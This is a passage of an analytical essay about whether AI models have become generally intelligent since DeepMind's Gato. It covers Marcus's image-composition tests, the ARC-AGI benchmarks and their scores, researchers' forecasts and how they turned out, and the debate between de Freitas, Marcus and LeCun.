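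Marcus offered new failures, and says that he found half a dozen in less than an hour. For one, he asked GPT-4o for a picture of a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

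But memorising the five descriptions can't fully explain GPT-4o's success. Marcus himself reports that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which wasn't one of the five. Alexander also points to other successes that were about as difficult. But the model failed when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven holding a key. He suspects that it loses track of long descriptions, much as a person does after hearing one once.

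These two explanations predict different patterns of error. If the model gets each requirement right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it will satisfy all five requirements in 86% of pictures but all fifteen in only 63%. Long descriptions would then fail often, even though the model handles each requirement well. If the model can't combine parts in new ways, it should also fail on short descriptions of unusual scenes, such as a horse riding an astronaut. Marcus's stage description tests both explanations at once, because it is long and asks for animals with the wrong number of legs or heads.

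A fairer test would use a program to generate descriptions by combining objects, features and relations at random after a model's training had ended, so that nobody could have prepared for them. Testers would vary the descriptions' length and strangeness separately and give the same descriptions to human artists. Consistent success on short, strange descriptions would count against Marcus's reply, particularly if the model's errors increased with length no faster than the artists' did. Repeated failure on short ones would support his reply.

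He predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and this standard could also be made measurable by counting the attempts a tester needs to find one. If a model fails on one description in ten, a tester needs about ten attempts, and if it fails on one in a thousand, about a thousand. The count would therefore estimate the failure rate, which a list of failures doesn't. Finding a failure can't settle the dispute, because Alexander has never expected a model without any. When Marcus offered to bet in 2022 that he could break GPT-4 within a day, Alexander declined because he also thought Marcus could do it.

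In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* (2022), Marcus calls compositionality his touchstone for AI and points to Winoground as a more systematic study of it. Scores on Winoground's 400 examples have since risen from chance to 69.75%, which is harder to attribute to a few patched prompts. Contamination remains possible, because Thrush and colleagues published the whole dataset in 2022.

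### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Tests of familiar kinds of task have a common weakness. A developer who knows what the task looks like can supply more training data for it, and the score will rise. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made this the starting point of "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019). He distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently it acquires new skills. In simplified form:

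intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new tasks / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how far a task departs from what the system already knows. The full definition averages over a range of tasks.

Agent57 passed the human tester's score in the Atari game Skiing after the equivalent of about 41 years of play. A person who reached the same score in an afternoon would be equally skilled at Skiing but would have learned it far more efficiently. Most evidence from multi-task models also counts for little under this definition. Gato can perform hundreds of control tasks, but it was trained on expert recordings of every one, so its success shows little about how efficiently it would learn another.

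Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, which might be scattered blocks dropping to the bottom. The solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid, with every square correct. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so memorising one rule doesn't solve the rest. The puzzles used for official scores are not public.

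### ARC-AGI from near zero to near 100%

For five years language models did very badly on these puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, in 2024, scored 5%. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in its training data, which is permitted but counts as experience in Chollet's formula.

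ARC Prize has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps the grids but makes the rules harder to find, often by combining several. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games, and a system's score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people.

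| Version | Early score | Later score, verified by ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0% (language models without reasoning, March 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

A near-zero score has thus become a poor guide to what models will still fail at a year later. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July 2026, four months after the benchmark's release. Scores rose sooner on each version than on the one before, although by the later versions developers knew about the tests and could work towards them.

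It is less certain that the models have become efficient learners in Chollet's sense. The hidden puzzles rule out memorised answers, but developers may still have trained the models on great numbers of similar puzzles, and they rarely publish how many they used. A score therefore measures skill on new puzzles after an unknown amount of practice, and nobody can calculate efficiency without knowing that amount.

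GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, using different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each state of the game to the model, records earlier moves and returns the model's actions. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and the foundation uses that result to compare models. The 99.9% came from its Provider Adapter harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what stays in the model's context during a game.

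The harness therefore accounts for 37 points. By Branwen's rule, the 99.9% establishes what Astra can do, and the lower score reflects poor conditions, such as a badly worded prompt. But a context manager handles part of the task, since remembering what a button did twenty moves ago is much of what an unfamiliar game requires. Whether this counts as help depends on how general the harness's features are. If they work equally well for office tasks and long conversations, they are as much a part of the system as its weights. If somebody tuned them on games like these, the tuning is experience that a human player didn't have. Testing Astra on new games with the adapter unchanged would help distinguish these cases. OpenAI says Astra saturates the test, while ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

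### Failures that remain in 2026

Training a model on a new skill can still make it worse at an old one. The Vero models of 2026 often got worse at other kinds of image question after training on a single kind, and training on all the categories together prevented this. But this means the developer has to keep examples of the old skills and train on them again alongside the new ones, whereas a person who spends a month learning to read maps doesn't need daily practice at describing photographs to remember how. A model can also learn a skill from examples in its prompt, called few-shot prompting, without changing its weights, but it loses the skill once the examples leave its context.

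Reliability is still uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that had scored 99.9% on games without instructions, was one of the six models that fell short in Epoch AI's trial on real staff tasks in November 2026. Unlike the games, office work often has no definite end and no program to detect when a task is finished. If an assistant is right nine times out of ten, someone else still has to find the error.

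None of these tests measures physical dexterity. ARC-AGI-3 accepts only simple commands, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model could pick up a block. In 2022, Gato failed in about half of its attempts to stack unfamiliar blocks with a real robot arm, and showing that models no longer have this weakness would require trials with real objects.

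## What researchers predicted and what happened

Reed and colleagues presented Gato on 12 May 2022, and within a week several well-known researchers had said publicly what they thought it meant for the future of AI. Such opinions have some value as evidence if they came with reasons or with predictions that later results could contradict. Four years later, some of those predictions can be checked.

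### Four readings of Gato

The boldest prediction came from Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind who had worked on Gato. The Next Web had published an opinion piece comparing Gato to a games console that stores 600 games. On 14 May de Freitas replied on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

The rest of his post, which people usually don't quote, lists the work that remained. Researchers had to make models bigger, safer, more compute-efficient and faster at producing output, and give them smarter memory, more modalities and "innovative data". Only the first item is scale in the sense of a larger network. He added that solving these problems would deliver AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable and versatile as a person), and that research on them was needed. He dismissed "philosophy about symbols", the argument that neural networks need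 something like the explicit rules of a conventional program. He wrote that big networks have no trouble creating and manipulating symbols.

He was therefore claiming that the field needed no new kind of idea, which is weaker than claiming that nothing was left to do. The claim is also hard to test, because he gave no date and "smarter memory" could describe almost any improvement to a model.

Marcus answered de Freitas in his essay that discussed DALL-E 2's red cube. He admitted that his nickname for the view, "Scaling-Uber-Alles", was not entirely fair, because de Freitas knew that size alone would not be enough. His main objection was to Sutton's argument, which de Freitas had endorsed. Marcus thought Sutton was almost correct about the past, but replied that success on a few problems does not guarantee success on all of them. His counterexamples were web browsers and spreadsheets, which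 still depend on knowledge that programmers put in by hand, and Flash Fill, a spreadsheet feature that learns a pattern from one example and does not depend on large amounts of data.

Marcus is right that past success doesn't guarantee future success, but this is a weak objection because Sutton only needed to show that further success was likely. Marcus also relied on induction. He argued that the typical failures of neural networks had not changed since Jerry Fodor and Steven Pinker described them in 1988, and that this called for a fundamental rethink. His induction did worse than Sutton's on the example he chose, drawing a red cube on a blue one. By 2025, GPT-4o could draw much harder scenes, though it still failed on long descriptions.

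Murray Shanahan, also at DeepMind, made the most careful claim. Marcus quotes him as seeing "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalisation. He was describing the evidence from Gato, so a later model that generalised well would not prove him wrong. Gato's results support him, because the comparison of three model sizes mostly used tasks from the training data. The exception, stacking blocks of new shapes, was a close variation on a training task.

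Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined in on 17 May. Choe (2022), in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*, reproduces his post. LeCun wrote that there is no such thing as AGI, because even humans are specialised, and he preferred to speak of human-level AI. The field was making some progress towards it. Scaling was necessary but not sufficient, since "we are still missing some fundamental concepts", a few of which might be around the corner. (Choe objected that LeCun had left out evolution, the shape of the body and the making of tools.)

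The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* lists what LeCun thought machines still had to learn:

- how the world works, by watching it as babies do
- how their own actions change the world
- how to make long-term predictions in abstract terms, when the world is only partly predictable
- how to reason and plan by predicting the effects of a series of actions
- how to break a complex task into simpler ones

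All of this had to be compatible with gradient-based training. LeCun said nobody knew how many more concepts were needed, so nobody could say how long it would take.

Gato illustrates his complaint quite well. Its loss ignored observations, so training never rewarded it for predicting what an action would do. But this was a design decision, which JAT reversed two years later by training its model to predict observations too. At least a simple version of one item on the list needed no new concept, although predicting the next screen of a game is much simpler than planning a journey.

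### Did anyone expect one network to do it?

Researchers also argued online that month about whether Gato was surprising. A member of DeepMind's safety team thought it wasn't, because Gato could have given a tenth of its weights to each domain, and about 100 million weights are more than enough to do well in domains like these. Reed and colleagues had shown something close to this themselves with their 79-million-weight network for Meta-World.

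The same researcher had also expected some benefit from sharing one network across tasks, but saw little sign of it. A new ability that none of the specialist networks had would have been more impressive, such as a robot carrying out an action that someone showed it by drawing an arrow on a picture. Until such an ability appeared, separate networks that used one another as tools seemed likely to be more useful.

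Another participant, who used machine learning at work, compared Gato to a cloud folder containing all the specialists, with a script to choose the right one. In this participant's view, a fine-tuned Gato should be compared with a fine-tuned copy of the specialist trained on the most similar task. Using the specialist would avoid the need to train Gato, and the smaller network would take less compute to run.

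Branwen disagreed, recalling that learning several Atari games in parallel used to fail completely. Less than four years earlier, getting one network to play 57 of them at a mediocre level had required PopArt and careful engineering. DeepMind had now trained on games, robots and captions all at once in the simplest way, and it had worked. Someone else concluded that building very large multimodal agents would take little or no fundamental progress, and that this removed one of the last barriers to reaching AGI by scaling up.

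One reply to the folder comparison was that the specialists may not be available. For example, people wrote the captions in Gato's data, so nobody trained a specialist to write them. Recordings can also come from a search program too slow to use live, or from a simulated robot that uses exact position data a real robot doesn't have. A network that imitates these recordings can be used where their source can't. But most of Gato's control tasks did have a working specialist, so the comparison was fair for the results that made Gato famous.

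The two sides were partly making different comparisons. Interference had clearly become less of an obstacle since 2018, as Branwen said. But some of the improvement came from Gato having an easier training problem. It copied recordings, while the PopArt agent learned by trial and error from rewards of very different sizes. Interference may also not have disappeared, since a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat Gato at Atari.

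The evidence from Gato on whether the tasks helped one another favours those who were unimpressed. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks* described it as fascinating that a fine-tuned Gato beat specially trained models on three of four new tasks. But those models had started from random weights. Against a network already trained on the same domain, Gato did better on only two of the four.

Evidence from larger models was more favourable to sharing. In 2023 a 30-billion-parameter joint model of speech and text outperformed separate speech and text models. When asked about this result, the DeepMind safety researcher said that such benefits were possible and likely to grow with scale, but that Gato had shown little of them. Household robots have since come close to the kind of ability the researcher had asked for. π0.5 was better at finding kinds of object absent from its robot recordings when its training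 also included web data.

### Forecasts with numbers

A numerical forecast is much easier to check than an interpretation of Gato. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted future scores on several benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares the forecasts for June 2022 with the actual scores.

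| Benchmark | Forecast (%) | Actual best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |

Progress was much faster than the forecasters expected, especially in mathematics. (On a third benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures, it was slower.)

The MATH score came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on scientific and mathematical text. PaLM itself scored 8.8%. The further training raised this to 33.6%, and generating many answers to each problem and choosing the most common one raised it to 50.3%. All three scores came from networks with 540 billion weights, so network size does not explain the improvement. The forecasters had, if anything, slightly overestimated what PaLM's size would achieve without these additions, but they missed the effect of better data and more computation at answering time.

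Some participants in the online debate about Gato also gave probabilities. One put 95% on nobody building a Gato 100 times as large, and 99.9% on nobody building one 1,000 times as large, because the training data would be too hard to produce and developers would have to find another way to get it. No such model has appeared, so the forecast has held so far. The same person gave a 50% chance that the largest version could learn almost any problem similar in scale to those in its training, which nobody can test without building it.

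According to *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, a 2022 explainer for non-specialists, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that spring was that AGI would arrive in 2035, about a decade earlier than the forecast before Gato was announced. The estimate combined 423 predictions and used a demanding definition of AGI, which included a Turing test (a test of whether judges can tell a machine from a person) with text, pictures and sound.

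It is too early to score that forecast, but a shift of ten years is odd in itself. Gato was a small model that copied existing systems, and researchers who followed the field closely said it was about what they had expected. PaLM, Chinchilla and DALL-E 2 had appeared in the preceding weeks, and forecasters may have been reacting to them too. If they moved their estimate by ten years because of Gato alone, either the earlier estimate was poorly informed or they overreacted.

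### Branwen's predictions for 2022 to 2024

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern Branwen made more than a dozen predictions for the two years after GPT-3's second anniversary. He later added comments to many of them, some dated 2025. The table lists a selection.

| Prediction | Branwen's later comment |
|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models | His most important wrong prediction |
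| Someone will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio did, and were sued |
| Deep learning will begin to replace older methods for data in tables | Largely true |
| The largest vision models will resist images altered to fool them | Not yet proven, and researchers dropped the subject |
| Models that train continuously will keep learning without special methods | Research still supports this, but nobody uses it in practice |
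| A larger Gato may or may not generalise remarkably well | Unknown |
| There will be at least one development that nobody expected | The success of ChatGPT |

Branwen graded his own predictions, some of which were not risky. A prediction that something unexpected will happen is almost sure to come true, and a prediction that something "may or may not" happen can't be wrong. He was mostly right about which kinds of data deep learning would handle next. His worst mistake was expecting Google and other companies to keep their models in the background, ranking search results. He did not foresee that a chat website would push all of them into releasing products.

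He left some predictions without comment. One was that PaLM would remain the largest dense transformer, because DeepMind's Chinchilla results favoured more data over more weights. This is hard to check because leading developers now rarely publish the sizes of their models. Another was that self-driving cars would make no major progress, since they could not run the largest models and needed extreme reliability.

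He also warned that most of the things his readers were imagining would fail to happen within two years, for no good reason. A key employee might leave, or managers might cancel a nearly finished project. He thought most of these things would happen within 10 to 20 years.

### Why no larger Gato followed

Branwen thought Gato's expected successor, which he called Gato2, should be able to control robots, write code, chat, generate images, fill in web forms and spreadsheets, and play games. DeepMind seemed to be planning something similar. In a 2022 podcast interview, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that Gato could be scaled up massively and that the company was doing so.

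Training a larger version of Gato would not have been prohibitively expensive. *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato* reports an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that training Gato would cost about $50,000 at public cloud prices, compared with at least $11 million for PaLM. Training a model with ten times as many weights on ten times as many tokens would take about 100 times the compute, or $5 million at the same price, which is less than half the estimate for PaLM.

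Branwen attributes the end of the project to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Its popularity alarmed Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered DeepMind to merge with Google Brain, the company's other AI laboratory, and concentrate on building a competing language model, Gemini. Branwen sees newer robot models based on multimodal language models as the first real return to Gato's approach.

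This is an outsider's account, but it fits the timing. If he is right, DeepMind ended the Gato line for commercial reasons, so its end is very little evidence about whether a larger Gato would have worked. The 95% forecast may then have come true for the wrong reason, because the forecaster had expected a shortage of data to be the obstacle.

A shortage of data may still have mattered, since DeepMind had to generate most of Gato's recordings itself. In 2023, a company choosing between a larger Gato and a language model had good technical reasons to choose the language model, even without ChatGPT.

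Branwen had doubts about how quickly a larger Gato would generalise. A language model first learns a huge number of facts, because each one lowers the loss. It learns to reason later, because reasoning only occasionally helps it predict the next word. A model with hundreds of control tasks has even more to memorise before a general method becomes useful. Gato could have been too small to learn such a method, even if a larger version would have learned one.

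### Language models took over most of Gato's tasks

Developers achieved much of Branwen's list from a different starting point, a large language model. They added image input, as DeepMind had done with Flamingo. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, and connected it to tools. To use a tool, a model writes a command, such as a search query or a short program. Other software runs the command and adds the result to the model's context, and the model continues from there.

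Tools have changed the answer to whether a model can be accurate on every topic, a question that troubled sceptics in 2022. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* described an article by GPT-3 about the United Methodist Church that got basic facts wrong, including how often the church holds its general conference. The documents the model lacked would fill a few gigabytes at most, but a model accurate on every topic might need a million or a billion such collections, so the essay concluded that scale would not help. It predicted more short-term benefit from training a large general model further for each use, as GitHub had done for programmers with Copilot.

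The essay was right that further training would bring large gains, as Minerva showed within weeks. It was less right that each subject would need its own model. A single model that can search can look up the dates of church conferences, a drug interaction or a court ruling without having memorised them.

The DeepMind safety researcher expected separate networks to use one another as tools, which has also come partly true. Today's assistants depend heavily on tools, but many of these are ordinary programs, and one network often handles conversation, code and pictures. The researcher had allowed for this, predicting that single networks would gradually take over tasks from combinations of parts, while people used new combinations for still harder tasks.

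Robots remain the main exception. The model that moves an arm is usually separate from the one that answers questions, even though PaLM-E, RT-2 and π0.5 all build on models already trained on text and images. Speed is one reason. Even Gato, a relatively small model, was slightly too slow for its robot arm, and Branwen doubted that a robot could ever run a model with 100 billion parameters in real time unless each action used only some of them.

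### De Freitas, Marcus and LeCun since 2025

In February 2025, Marcus (2025) declared in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment. He quoted de Freitas, who had by then left DeepMind, but cut off his list of remaining work after "compute efficient", leaving out memory, modalities and data. The omission makes de Freitas sound much more committed to size alone than he was.

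Marcus warned in March 2022 that scaling laws are only observations, which might stop holding, and that predicting words is not the same as comprehension. Sam Altman of OpenAI and LeCun both mocked him for it, although LeCun agreed that scaling was not enough. By the end of 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was making the same point about scaling laws. Marcus also cited Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still made elementary mistakes.

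He accepted that extra computation when a model answers a question would help with some problems, but doubted it would rescue the approach. Developers were demonstrating this technique on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and he thought it unlikely to work well on open-ended problems.

Epoch AI's index partly supports Marcus on pure scaling, because models without reasoning training have improved much more slowly than the best models since September 2024. His forecast for the new methods was much too pessimistic; ARC-AGI-2 scores rose rapidly over the following year. His doubt about open-ended work has held up better, since none of the models in Epoch AI's trial with real staff tasks met the standard for an employee.

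LeCun has become more skeptical of scaling since 2022, when he called it necessary. In May 2025, Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quoted him as saying that reaching human-level AI by scaling up language models is "just not going to happen." He also advises researchers not to work on language models.

His claim about "just" scaling is hard to test because no leading developer does only that any more. His list from 2022 is easier to check. GPT-6 Astra, a descendant of the models he had judged inadequate, made progress on two of his items in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a player has to discover what each action does and use that to plan. These games are small, though, and far more predictable than a real setting such as a kitchen.

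De Freitas's position on method has held up best of the three. Most of the improvement since 2022 came from things on his list, such as new data and more modalities, and from reinforcement learning, which he did not mention. Developers did not have to build symbolic rules into the networks to achieve it. Marcus could reply that a model that runs a program to do arithmetic relies on the kind of classical software he defended. But de Freitas had described symbols as "tools in the world" that networks could learn to use, and a model that writes its own program fits that description well.

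Predictions about scale have a more mixed record. Larger models did keep improving, as de Freitas and Branwen expected. But Minerva's jump on MATH and the faster progress since 2024 both owed much to changes in training and to computation used while answering. Nobody knows how much the models of 2022 would have improved through size alone, because developers changed other things at the same time.

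### Whether to call the models generally intelligent

Critics in 2022 denied that Gato was generally intelligent, but they defined general intelligence in very different ways, and the models of 2026 meet only some of those definitions.

A writer at The Next Web called Gato a bundle of narrow models and defined a general intelligence as one that could learn to do new things without prior training. Gato was a single network, but it fails this test because it needed fine-tuning for new tasks. GPT-6 Astra comes much closer because it succeeds at unfamiliar games, though OpenAI has not published how many similar games it was trained on.

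Marcus defines AGI as AI that is at least as good, as resourceful and as wide-ranging as human intelligence. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not meet this standard if it can't do the ordinary work of a research organisation well enough to be hired. The participant who compared Gato to a cloud folder thought even a weak general intelligence would know how to fine-tune itself for a new task or do something equivalent. Current models still don't retain skills they pick up from a prompt.

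O'Reilly's essay suggests that intelligence requires some kind of agency, such as a dog's refusal to sit, which none of the benchmarks discussed here measures. It also points out that people expect a general AI to play chess and Go at an expert level, although its author is fair at chess and poor at Go. If general intelligence means moderate ability at many things and great ability at a few, as it does in people, a model can qualify and still fail at some tasks.

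LeCun would not use the term for any of these systems, or for people. His objection matters in practice because everybody can agree on what a model can do and still dispute the label. OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, for example, agree on Astra's scores but describe their significance very differently.
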